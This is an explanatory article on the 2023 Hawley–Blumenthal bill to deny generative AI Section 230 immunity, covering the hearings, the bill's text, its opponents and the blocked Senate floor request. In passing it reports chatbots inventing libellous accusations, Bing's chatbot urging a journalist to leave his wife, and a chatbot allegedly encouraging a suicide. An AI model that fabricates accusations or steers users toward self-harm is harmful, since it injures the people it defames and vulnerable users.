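# The Hawley–Blumenthal campaign to deny generative AI Section 230 immunity

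## Section 230 and the hearings that led to the bill, 1996 to June 2023

In June 2023 US Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a short bill to stop companies from using Section 230 as a defence in cases about generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video from a prompt or other input. Section 230 (47 U.S.C. 230), a federal provision enacted in 1996, protects online services and their users from most liability for content that someone else provided. The bill, which never became law, grew out of an older dispute over social media in which the two senators had started on different sides.

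### How Section 230 works

Congress passed Section 230 in response to two conflicting defamation rulings, described in the law firm Arnold & Porter's survey *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (2022). In the first, a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a newsletter that an outside contributor published on one of its forums. In the second, a New York state court treated a rival service, Prodigy, as a publisher because its "Board Leaders" removed messages that broke its guidelines. A service therefore risked more liability if it moderated its boards. Chris Cox, then a Republican representative from California, called the Prodigy ruling "backward" on the House floor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*. Cox and Ron Wyden, then a Democratic representative from Oregon and now a senator,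 wrote Section 230 to undo that ruling.

The core of the statute is subsection (c)(1), the publisher protection. It bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from another "information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that gives many users access to a server, including websites, apps, social networks and search engines. An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing content. A company can be both, and the statute does not protect it from liability for content it helped create or develop.

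At a March 2023 hearing, the appellate lawyer Jennifer Bennett gave senators two examples to show which claims Section 230 blocks (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Platform Accountability*, 2023). If someone writes on Facebook that Bennett is a murderer and she sues Facebook, Section 230 blocks the claim because it treats Facebook as the publisher of another person's words. If an online background-check company sells a report on her without checking that she consented, as credit-reporting law requires, she can sue, because her claim rests on the company's failure to check and would be the same whatever the report contained.

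A separate moderation rule, subsection (c)(2)(A), protects a service that voluntarily and in good faith removes material it considers objectionable. Subsection (e) lists exceptions. Section 230 is no defence to a federal criminal charge, and it does not affect intellectual property law or communications privacy law. States may enforce only laws that are consistent with it. In 2018 Congress added an exception, or carve-out, for certain sex-trafficking cases. That was still the most recent change to the statute when the Senate Commerce Committee marked the law's thirtieth anniversary in March 2026 (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*).

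Much of Section 230's practical value is that a defendant can raise it in a motion to dismiss, before the exchange of documents and testimony that makes a lawsuit expensive. A company that cannot use the defence may still win, since the plaintiff has to prove defamation, negligence or whatever else the claim alleges, but the win may come only after that expense. Daphne Keller, a platform-law specialist at Stanford and former Google lawyer, told the 2026 hearing about Veoh, a video site much like YouTube that won its case but went bankrupt in the process. Veoh's case was about copyright, which Section 230 does not cover, so it shows how expensive litigation can be but is little evidence of the statute's own effects.

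### Whether a chatbot's output is someone else's content

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, made it hard to say who the other "provider" of its answers was. A user writes the prompt, many other people wrote the text on which OpenAI trained the model, and the model composes the answer. No court had ruled on the point, and the Supreme Court had never interpreted Section 230. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the test that lower courts used, under which a service loses its protection if it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful.

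The result of the test depends on small factual differences. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, for an open text box in which users described the person they wanted, even if some descriptions were discriminatory. The protection did not cover search and email systems that the company built to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* another court protected Google over a search result that seemed to link a man to a case of indecency with a child, because Google's software had only trimmed spaces and changed fonts in other people's text. In *FTC v. Accusearch* a website lost protection after it paid researchers to obtain confidential telephone records, which it then sold.

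Cox and Wyden, who wrote Section 230, thought that it did not cover chatbots. To be protected, a provider must not have contributed to creating or developing the content, Cox told *The Washington Post* in 2023, in remarks that Reason quotes, so for material that ChatGPT creates "Section 230 will not be a defense". In one real case, ChatGPT falsely said that a named law professor had sexually harassed a student and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. "Section 230 clearly would not protect that, in my view," Cox said in Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn't protect AI chatbots*. The two men's opinion mattered a good deal in Congress but would matter less in court, because judges apply the enacted text and are not bound by what its sponsors say about it 27 years later.

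Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, reached the same conclusion from the statute's text. In "Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT", published by Lawfare, he argued that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, drafts its own sentences, so courts would probably see the company as at least a co-author. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, allowed in *Sorry Sydney* that the writers of the training data, the company and the user might all be co-creators. That does not help the company, because the statute withholds protection from anyone responsible "in part" for creating the content.

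Jess Miers, a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, answered Perault and the two authors in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). Miers argued that ChatGPT produces nothing until a user prompts it, and that its output comes from a statistical process run over text that other people put online. On this view, it resembles search engines, which courts had protected for years, and autocomplete, since a language model also works by predicting the next plausible word. Two trial courts had already protected search engines whose suggested search terms linked a plaintiff's name to something embarrassing, reasoning that the suggestions only reflected what other websites and users had typed.

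The false accusation against the law professor is the hardest case for this argument. The operator of a search engine that returns a libel can point to the page where somebody else wrote it. When a chatbot invents the libel, no such page exists, and the only other person involved is a user who may have asked an innocent question. The analogy is much stronger where a chatbot quotes or closely summarises a source. The third answer is therefore that immunity depends on the use. The Congressional Research Service quotes scholars who place generative AI products on "something like a spectrum", with search-like retrieval at the protected end and creative writing at the other. On that view, the same product could have the defence for one answer but not for the next. This was probably the best forecast of how courts would proceed under the existing law, but it gave little help to anyone who wanted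 to know in advance whether a lawsuit could go ahead.

The Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* on 21 February 2023. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom Islamic State gunmen killed in Paris in 2015, had sued Google because YouTube's algorithms recommended the group's videos. Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and "is not protected". Those verbs come from Section 230's list of what a protected service's software may do. Gorsuch immediately added "Let's assume that's right" and used the assumption to ask about recommendations, the actual dispute, so the remark was a weaker sign of where the Court would go than Perault took it to be.

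### The March hearing and what each senator had wanted

Two weeks later, on 8 March, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a hearing on *Gonzalez* and Section 230 reform. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

Hawley first objected to Section 230 over censorship. His Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act, introduced in 2019, would have given the largest platforms immunity only if they satisfied the Federal Trade Commission that they did not moderate in a politically biased way. Blumenthal objected to the law over harm to users. As attorney general of Connecticut, about fifteen years before the hearing, he had suggested repeal to his staff, who protested that the law was "the Bible of the internet". In the Senate he helped to write the 2018 exception for sex trafficking and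 co-sponsored bills on child sexual abuse material and children's safety online. The two senators' aims conflicted, because Hawley's bill would have made platforms warier of removing posts, while Blumenthal wanted them to remove more.

By March 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal agreed that victims should be able to sue. Hawley told the hearing that it was time "to give victims their day in court", and conceded that Republicans were as much to blame as Democrats for the lack of progress, "if not more". He had filed a brief in *Gonzalez* arguing that courts had read the statute too broadly. In his view, Congress meant to keep the older common-law rule that distributors such as booksellers are liable for unlawful material only if they knew or should have known about it. He distrusted regulators, who he said end up on the side of the companies, and preferred to let "the little guy" hire a lawyer and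 get at the companies' internal documents. He said lawsuits had finally changed the tobacco industry.

Andrew Sullivan, president of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, thought this would hurt the wrong people, because the richest firms could afford to defend themselves while a community or church website with a discussion page would face the same liability without the money. More than three dozen groups, companies and academics raised a similar concern with the two senators in the *Section 230 Coalition Letter for SJC 3.8 hearing* (2023), posted by the Association of Research Libraries. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, disagreed, saying that small platforms have small problems and that small companies in Europe had complied with stricter rules quite easily. Neither witness gave the senators any figures.

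Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at the University of Miami and a severe critic of Section 230, advised Congress against singling out one category of bad content or one technology at a time, as the senators' bill would later do with generative AI. The 2018 carve-out had singled out one category of content, and sex workers had complained that it made them less safe. Franks wanted a general standard that would deny protection to any service showing "deliberate indifference" to unlawful content. When Blumenthal asked about AI near the end of the hearing, she again recommended fixing the incentive for everyone rather than trying to sort algorithms from artificial intelligence.

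The other witnesses disagreed about chatbots. Farid said that a company whose chatbot persuades someone to commit harm has no immunity, because "this is your content." Bennett also saw the harm in what ChatGPT "might spit out". Sullivan called AI output just "another piece of content" that somebody else had made, and did not think it belonged in the conversation about Section 230. Blumenthal concluded that Congress could start on reform without waiting for a precise definition of AI.

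### The May hearing

The same subcommittee held a hearing on AI on 16 May, with three witnesses: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. In his opening statement, Blumenthal called Section 230 a mistake that Congress should not repeat. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that senators returned to it repeatedly.

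Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, reminded Altman that he had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI. Altman did not dispute this, but said he did not yet know the right answer and that a very new technology needed a new framework. He added that people who use the tools and those who build products on them bear some of the responsibility. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pressed him on whether OpenAI was claiming that Section 230 covered its product. "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework," Altman said. Asked whether a person harmed by ChatGPT could sue under existing law, he said the question was beyond his legal expertise, then said that companies should bear clear responsibility. When Graham asked again whether he claimed any protection like Section 230's, Altman said no.

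Altman's answers were politically useful to the bill's future sponsors because the head of the best-known AI company had disclaimed Section 230 immunity under oath. They did not bind OpenAI's lawyers in a later case, and the "totally new approach" to liability that Altman asked for could turn out stricter or more lenient than ordinary tort law.

Montgomery told Graham that IBM was not a platform company and had long argued that Section 230 protection should depend on reasonable care. She later said that AI "is not a shield" and that a lender is as responsible for discriminating through an AI tool as through an employee. Marcus distinguished between reproducing content and generating it, and wanted liability where people suffer harm.

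Others had spent the morning discussing a new licensing agency, which Altman and Marcus favoured but Hawley expected the industry to capture. In the second round of questions, Hawley asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He proposed a federal private right of action, a statutory right for individuals to bring their own claims over harms such as medical or election misinformation from an AI system. Altman, puzzled, asked, "Can't people sue us?" Hawley replied that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI, but that no federal law guaranteed that an injured person could sue either.

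Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more, which is too slow for many of the harms at issue, and that existing law has gaps, for example where someone spreads misinformation wholesale and no single false statement is the injury. He also challenged an assumption that everyone else in the room seemed to share, saying "we don't even know that 230 does or does not apply here". Hawley said that Congress could easily settle that by declaring that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI, and Marcus called this an important start. That proposal is the core of the June bill, but it was the smaller part of what Hawley had asked for, because removing a defence does not create a new legal claim.

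### From the hearing to the five principles

Two days later, on 18 May, the Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez* without interpreting Section 230. In a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the justices held unanimously that similar allegations did not make a platform an accomplice to terrorism. They found that the Gonzalez family's complaint failed for largely the same reason, however Section 230 was interpreted. Marketplace called it a win for the technology industry. Wyden and Cox welcomed the outcome that September in *The authors of Section 230* (2023), a commentary whose headline credited the Court with "much-needed certainty" and called AI "uncharted territory". The ruling left Hawley, who had hoped the Court would narrow the law, with only Congress to turn to.

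A carve-out for AI suited both senators better than another attempt at general reform. Lawmakers had promised for years to amend Section 230 but had achieved little, and generative AI gave them an opening, as Axios' *First look* put it. Much of the deadlock was over whether platforms remove too many posts or too few. Lawsuits over a chatbot's own answers do not involve that dispute, so Hawley could set aside his complaint about censorship and Blumenthal did not have to concede anything to it. Blumenthal also wanted to act before the industry grew as large and established as social media had, and Hawley could present the measure as siding with ordinary people against powerful companies. He had opened the May hearing by asking how the technology could serve the liberty of Americans and "not … the power of the few".

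On 7 June Hawley published five principles for AI legislation and circulated them to colleagues. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) described him that day as a right-wing populist in "unusual alignment" with the liberal Blumenthal. Akin Gump's *Senate Republican Introduces Legislation on AI Guiding Principles* (2023) lists the five:

- a private right of action
- a ban on collecting sensitive personal data for AI models without consent, with stiff penalties
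- age limits on use
- a block on importing AI chips and related technology from China, and on American companies helping China's AI development
- a licensing system for those who work on generative AI models

The last principle, licensing, is hard to reconcile with Hawley's warning three weeks earlier that regulators serve the companies they regulate, because a regulator would have to issue the licences. The first, a right to sue, is the proposal he had put to Altman. None of the five principles, as the law firm lists them, mentions Section 230, but a right to sue is worth little if the defendant can use Section 230 to have the suit dismissed at the outset. On 14 June, a week after the principles appeared, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny generative AI companies that defence.

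## What the bill said, who backed it and who opposed it

The two-page No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, S. 1993, would have added one exception and one definition to Section 230. Most of the later argument was about a few words in each.

### The exception and the definition

The U.S. Senate bill *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* would have added an exception to Section 230 as subsection (e)(6). Section 230 would no longer have limited a lawsuit or prosecution against an interactive computer service when "the conduct underlying the claim or charge" involved generative AI that the service itself used or provided. Only the protection for good-faith moderation, (c)(2)(A), would still have applied. The drafters seem to have taken much of this wording from the 2018 exception for sex trafficking, subsection (e)(5) of Section 230, which the U.S. Code titles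 *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*.

The exception covered both federal and state law. Section 230 was already no defence to federal criminal charges, so the change in criminal law would have been to let state prosecutors bring cases. In civil cases, companies would have lost the publisher protection in (c)(1) and the protection from state laws that conflict with Section 230. They would also have lost (c)(2)(B), which protects those who give others the technical means to block material, such as filtering software.

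"Provision" covers a company that offers a chatbot to the public. Because the bill also covered "use", it would have removed immunity in any claim involving a provider's own use of generative AI, whether or not the provider sold it, as the Congressional Research Service noted. But the bill applied only to use or provision "by the interactive computer service", so if someone wrote a libel with ChatGPT and pasted it into Facebook, Facebook would probably have kept its defence. The bill had no exemption for small companies and no requirement that a company know about the unlawful content.

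The bill's definition of generative AI, a new subsection (f)(5), covered any AI system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides. A system that could generate such media met the definition even when it was used for something else. A website that used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to check whether a post broke its rules would have been using generative AI even if the model only answered yes or no. The bill did not define "artificial intelligence" or "novel", so courts would have had to decide whether, for example, a simple spellchecker counted.

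### The sponsors' reasons and their summary

Hawley and Blumenthal presented the bill as applying a lesson from social media. In the press release from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), Hawley said that Congress could not "make the same mistakes with generative AI" as it had with Big Tech, and repeated his call for victims to have their day in court. Blumenthal wanted AI companies to answer for the business decisions they make while developing products. He called the bill a first step towards writing the rules of AI, within a wider framework that "targets risk and protects the public". Gizmodo's *Senators Introduce Bill to Exempt AI from Section 230 Protections* quotes him as saying earlier that week, at a hearing on AI and human rights, that without a clarification of Section 230 "we're in for a whole new world of hurt".

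The press release's one example of harm was deepfakes, lifelike false images of real people that could ruin someone's life over things they never said or did. The bill would have applied to the company whose tool made the image, but usually not to the social network where most people saw it.

Hawley's office summarised the bill in two points, neither of which matches the text. The first was that it would strip immunity from "AI companies", but the text applies to any interactive computer service that uses or provides generative AI. Lawyers at the US law firm Proskauer thought that the bill might reach every service with some generative AI built in, and that this might be more than the drafters intended.

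The second point was that the bill would "empower" Americans harmed by generative AI to sue AI companies in federal or state court. The bill created no right to sue, although Axios reported this point as one of its provisions. Hawley had listed a private right of action among his principles a week earlier, but the bill did not include one. A plaintiff would still have had to prove a wrong, causation and damage under existing law. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the First Amendment might also have protected the AI's output.

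The sponsors said they wanted to "clarify" the law. Above the Law's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, republished from Techdirt, asked why they needed a bill if Section 230 already did not cover AI companies. The objection was weak, because legislatures often settle doubtful points, but Hawley's position was inconsistent. He had told Altman in May that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI, yet by early 2024 his office was describing a "sweetheart government deal that currently shields" AI companies, in *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed, Defends Americans' Right to Protect Themselves*.

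### One libel in three versions

Suppose that a bookkeeper finds a false statement online that she stole from her employer, and she sues the company that runs the service.

In the first version, a chatbot invented the accusation in answer to a question. The bill would bar the company from trying a Section 230 defence, which it could try under current law, though probably without success if Cox, Wyden and Perault are right. The bookkeeper would still have to prove libel, including that the company was at fault. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. "How do you show that for an AI program?" Jeff Kosseff, a law professor at the US Naval Academy who wrote a history of Section 230, asked Gizmodo. A private person such as the bookkeeper can usually win by proving negligence, but would have to show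 what a careful AI company would have done differently.

She might also struggle to show any harm. That month, a Georgia radio host had filed the first libel case against OpenAI because ChatGPT had allegedly made up an accusation of embezzlement. According to the Techdirt article in Above the Law, only one reporter had seen the text, and he seemed to have recognised it as false.

In the second version, a user writes the accusation and the site's AI tool corrects the grammar. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, addressed nearly the same situation in *Roommates.com* in 2008. It explained that a site operator who corrects spelling or trims a post for length keeps immunity if the edits have nothing to do with what makes the post unlawful, but one who deletes the word "not" from a sentence saying that someone "did not steal the artwork" loses it.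 Under current law, then, the site in the bookkeeper's case would have a good chance of early dismissal. Under the bill, the bookkeeper could argue that the site used generative AI on the post she was suing over, and the site might lose its defence even though the tool added nothing to the accusation.

In the third version, the user writes the accusation unaided and the site uses AI to moderate posts. If the AI lets the post through, current law protects the site, because the Ninth Circuit treats any decision about whether to exclude a user's material as immune. Under the bill, the bookkeeper could argue that the AI check was part of the conduct behind her claim. If the AI takes the post down and the user who wrote it sues, the site could no longer rely on the publisher protection and would have to show that it removed the post voluntarily and in good faith.

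### The coalition letter

On 11 December 2023, as Hawley prepared to ask the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a coalition wrote to the Senate's two party leaders, Chuck Schumer and Mitch McConnell, to oppose it. TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, organised the letter. A copy posted by the R Street Institute (2023), a free-market think tank, has ten organisations on it, and one posted by CCIA (2023), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, has fourteen, apparently because four joined late. The fourteen were:

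- the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which work on civil liberties
- Americans for Prosperity, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the R Street Institute and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, from the free-market right
- CCIA, Chamber of Progress, and the Software & Information Industry Association, which are trade associations
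- the Association of Research Libraries, the Copia Institute and TechFreedom

The trade associations had an obvious interest in the outcome. The civil liberties groups were mainly concerned about speech, and their opposition alongside Americans for Prosperity made it somewhat easier for senators of either party to justify opposing the bill.

The signatories mainly objected that the bill was too broad. They argued that its definition of generative AI took in autocomplete and autocorrect, and perhaps grammar checkers, and that platforms also used AI to recommend and moderate posts. They said a platform could not reliably tell whether a user had copied in text from one of its own AI tools, so it would have to give up such tools or risk liability for every post. In their coalition letter, they called this "tantamount to a full repeal of Section 230". Ari Cohn, a lawyer at TechFreedom, said in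 the group's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk* that the bill "draws a line with a backhoe rather than a scalpel".

They gave the example of a musician who writes libellous lyrics and has a platform's generative AI tool sing them. The company that provided the tool could be sued and would have no Section 230 defence, even though the musician wrote every defamatory word. They thought the same might be true if the tool could have produced the vocals but didn't. The example is a good one because the AI clearly contributes to the song but not to what makes it libellous.

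The signatories also pointed out that the publisher protection covers both users and providers, while the bill took it away only from providers. A person who manipulated ChatGPT into producing a libel might then repost it with immunity while OpenAI faced the lawsuit. That person probably wouldn't be immune, however, because someone who coaxes a libel out of a chatbot is probably responsible "in part" for creating it. The objection is stronger in the case of a stranger who only reposts the libel.

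The letter cited a bill introduced in the Texas House in March 2023. It would have made it a crime to provide information on how to obtain abortion-inducing drugs, and would have made online services liable for letting Texans reach material that helps people get an abortion. Section 230 would have blocked enforcement against services that host other people's posts. The signatories said S. 1993 would have let Texas enforce such a law against any service that offered generative AI tools or used them for moderation. The risk was greatest for the maker of a chatbot that answered a question about abortion pills, because the answer itself would be the offence. But if Cox and Wyden are right, Section 230 already does not protect the maker from such a law, and the maker would have to rely on the First Amendment even without S. 1993.

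The signatories' last main argument was about cost: a plaintiff who plausibly alleged that generative AI was "somehow involved" could prolong a weak case enough to extract a settlement. They argued that the good-faith moderation protection would not help much, because good faith depends on facts that a judge usually cannot settle on a motion to dismiss. Courts had instead been using the publisher protection to dismiss most lawsuits over moderation. The signatories added that nobody knew how to establish the "good faith" of an AI.

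### Whether the bill amounted to repeal

The argument that the bill would repeal Section 230 almost entirely assumes that generative AI is "involved" in a legal claim whenever it is present somewhere on the site. Courts could have read the bill more narrowly, because it required AI to be involved in "the conduct underlying the claim", a phrase that a court had already interpreted.

In *Jane Does v. Reddit, Inc*, parents sued Reddit because users had posted sexual images of their children. The 2018 sex-trafficking carve-out applies only if "the conduct underlying the claim" violates the criminal trafficking statute. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held, in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, that this meant Reddit's own conduct and not its users'. Smith took the meaning of "underlying" from a Supreme Court case about a woman who bought a rail ticket in Massachusetts and was injured by a train in Austria.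 Her claim was about the accident, so the ticket sale could not bring it into an American court. On this approach, the conduct underlying a claim means the facts that matter most to proving it. The Ninth Circuit (2026) still applied the own-conduct rule in August 2026, in a trafficking claim against WebGroup.

If courts had read S. 1993 in the same way, a social network would have kept its defence for a post that a user typed unaided, even if autocomplete was available. Autocomplete would matter even less to that claim than the ticket did to the passenger's, since she had at least used the ticket. The site would probably also have kept its defence if the grammar tool had corrected a libellous post, because the correction does not help prove the libel. But if a user sued because the AI had removed their post, the site would have lost its publisher protection however courts read the bill, since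 the removal is the basis of the claim.

This is only an analogy, and courts could have rejected it. The 2018 carve-out requires that the conduct *constitute* a crime, while S. 1993 set a much looser test, requiring only that the conduct *involve* generative AI. Smith also relied on the presumption that criminal statutes require knowledge, which would not apply to an ordinary libel claim. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit would not have had to follow the ruling.

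"Full repeal" was therefore an overstatement, but the objection about early dismissal is stronger. A judge considering a motion to dismiss must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. If the bookkeeper plausibly alleged that the site's AI had rewritten the accusation, the site might have to hand over documents before it could prove that the tool had only moved a comma. Under the narrower reading, a judge could dismiss the case early only if her own complaint showed that the AI was incidental.

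### The innovation argument

The R Street Institute opposed the bill mainly on economic grounds. In *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, which it published five days before the letter, Adam Thierer and Shoshana Weissmann wrote that Section 230 had probably generated more economic growth than any other provision Congress had enacted in recent decades. They noted that the digital economy made up 10.3 percent of US GDP in 2021 and supported 8 million jobs, and that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies by market value were American. They warned that the bill would slow American developers just as Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were releasing powerful open models.

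These figures show how large the industry had become under Section 230, but not how much of that growth the law caused. They also describe websites that host or link to other people's material. Whether Section 230 protected generative AI was still in dispute, so AI developers may never have had the immunity the bill would have removed.

The R Street Institute also argued that no AI company could prevent misuse. ChatGPT refused a request for a harmful lie about the actor Tony Danza. But when told to assume that Danza hated puppies and make up a reason, it suggested a rare allergy and labelled the story as fiction. Someone could remove the label and publish the story as fact, and the institute said that OpenAI would then be liable. The bill would have removed only one of OpenAI's defences, however. The company could still have argued that it supplied labelled fiction to a person who asked for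 fiction, and that the libel began when that person removed the label.

The same confusion appears in R Street's *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy*. In one example, Google is liable for tax fraud because a user had Gemini correct the grammar in false tax documents, even if Google did not know they were false. But fraud normally requires intent, and federal tax charges were already outside Section 230. Another example, in which the writing assistant Grammarly edits a user's libel about Taylor Swift, is closer to the real problem, but R Street claimed only that Swift "would be allowed to sue". R Street also used Hawley's complaint about censorship against the bill, arguing that companies afraid of lawsuits would review what people made with their tools and block anything controversial.

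Conservatives also opposed the bill on moral grounds. National Review's *A Misguided Proposal for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compared Section 230 to the common-sense rule that if one customer assaults another in a bar, the law usually blames the attacker and not the owner. The comparison works for the musician's lyrics and for the user whose grammar the site corrected, but not for an accusation that a chatbot invented, because then there is no other customer to blame.

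### Outside supporters

Few outside endorsements of S. 1993 are on record. The June press release names no child-safety, consumer or victims' group that backed the bill, and LegiScan's *US SB1993* (2023) lists only Hawley and Blumenthal as sponsors.

Scholars who thought AI companies should answer for their products did not necessarily want this bill. Kosseff told Gizmodo that if people routinely trust a chatbot that is a "defamation machine, someone needs to be accountable for that", but also said of the bill, "We don't know if this would even be necessary." Franks had advised against a carve-out for a single technology. The bill had little support, perhaps partly because people who believed Section 230 did not cover chatbots had little need for it, and many who believed it did wanted to keep the protection.

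Groups with similar aims became more visible later, when they supported other measures. In May 2025 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation asked Congress for hearings after reports that Meta's chatbot would hold sexually explicit conversations with child accounts (*AngelQ and NCOSE Urge Congressional Hearings Over Section 230*). In February 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, published a coalition letter against giving AI companies Section 230-style immunity, as part of a campaign to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws.

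The group's president, Brad Carson, made the fullest case for a carve-out a month later, in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), to the Senate Commerce Committee. Carson argued that a company selects a model's training data, tunes the model and sets the terms on which it runs, so the model's output is not the content of "another" and Section 230 does not apply. He still wanted Congress to say so, because he feared that courts might extend the immunity to AI. *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 appeals court decision, had read Section 230 to protect services even when they knew about specific harmful posts, and later courts had extended the immunity further. Carson endorsed a newer bill by Hawley and Durbin and suggested a boundary that S. 1993 had lacked. A platform might keep its protection for hosting what users post, including posts made with AI, while a company that designs, trains and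 deploys a model would have none for the model's output.

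## The blocked floor request of December 2023

On 8 September 2023, less than three months after introducing the bill, Hawley and Blumenthal released an outline for a much broader AI law, which Blumenthal called "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections". He hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

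In the framework, posted on Blumenthal's Senate website, the two senators proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to test their models before release and report serious incidents, and the body could audit them. Its staff would follow strict conflict-of-interest rules meant to prevent industry capture, which Hawley had worried about in May. The senators also wanted export controls on advanced models, watermarks or similar technical labels on deepfakes, a right to human review of AI decisions about a person, and strict limits on generative AI for children.

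The outline mentioned Section 230 in one clause, under legal accountability. The senators wanted individuals to be able to sue when an AI system invaded their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused another harm that courts recognise. They wanted Congress to fill any gaps in existing law, including by "clarifying that Section 230 does not apply to A.I." This went further than the June bill because it covered all AI and came with a right to sue, but the outline did not define AI or include statutory text.

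The subcommittee held a hearing on the framework the following week, according to the law firm Crowell's *Oversight of AI*. But in December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass only the June bill, arguing in part that it "doesn't contain regulation".

### The way around the Commerce Committee

Hawley and Blumenthal led the Judiciary subcommittee that had held the hearings. But their bill amended the Communications Act, so the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was the ranking member. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, chaired the committee and set its agenda, so Cruz was not the only reason it never took up the bill. ProPublica's *S.1993* (2023) lists only two actions on the bill, its introduction and its referral, both on 14 June.

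There are few ways to get a bill past a committee that does not act on it. The Congressional Research Service's *How Measures Are Brought to the Senate Floor* (2017) explains that the Senate can take up a bill by simple majority, but that opponents can usually filibuster the motion to do so. By custom the majority leader makes such motions, and Hawley belonged to the minority. His practical option was unanimous consent, which the Senate regularly uses to pass uncontroversial bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Bypassing Senate Committees* describes how senators use it for a bill that is still in committee. The process usually goes like this:

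1. Party leaders "hotline" the bill. Each Senate office receives a recorded message saying that a leader wants to pass the bill without debate. An office that objects tells its party's floor staff, and silence counts as agreement.
2. If a senator gives notice of an objection, known as a hold, the leaders often drop the request. Nothing prevents the bill's sponsor from making it on the floor anyway.
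3. On the floor, the sponsor asks for several things at once. The Senate would discharge the committee (take the bill away from it), bring up the bill immediately, treat it as passed, and set aside any motion to reconsider, which makes the result final.
4. The presiding officer asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the bill passes the Senate without a recorded vote. A single objection defeats the request.

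Opponents of S. 1993 had expected this for at least a week. On 7 December James Erwin wrote that the sponsors would try to pass the bill that day and that members of the Commerce Committee would block them (Erwin, in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Bill Threatens National Security*), but nothing happened. The technology blog Techdirt, which campaigned against the bill, reported rumours of two attempts that week and another on Tuesday 12 December. Techdirt's *Josh Hawley Back To Try To Hotline His Awful AI/Section 230 Bill* gave the time as 5:30 pm. Techdirt had heard that Cruz or Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, might object, but that no Democrat was interested. These reports were second-hand, and it is unclear whether party leaders ever hotlined the bill or whether Hawley knew that an objection was coming.

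### Hawley's case

Hawley made the request on Wednesday 13 December, during a debate on the annual defence bill, so the exchange appears in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). Blumenthal did not speak.

Hawley talked mostly about children and parents. He said Microsoft's Bing chatbot had told a married journalist that he was not in love with his wife and should leave her. He said another chatbot, which he did not name, had asked a user why, if he wanted to die, he had not done it sooner. According to Hawley, the man "took the advice of this technology" and killed himself.

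He then said that 58 percent of "kids" had used generative AI in the past year, and that almost 30 percent had used it for anxiety or mental health issues, 22 percent for problems with friends and 16 percent for family conflicts. He gave no source, but the figures match the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Survey Research on Parent, Student, and Teacher Experiences* (2023), an online survey of 1,029 students in grades 9 to 12. The 58 percent is a share of all the students, but the other three figures are shares of the roughly 200 who had used AI to look into a topic for personal reasons. About 58 students had therefore reported using it for anxiety or mental health, roughly 6 percent of everyone surveyed. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the pollsters asked only the smaller group this question, but it is probably far below 30 percent.

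Hawley may have taken the figures from the press. An article in LA School Report, an education news site, gave the same three percentages in the same order without mentioning the smaller group. The Center for Democracy and Technology itself opposed the bill and had signed the coalition letter two days earlier.

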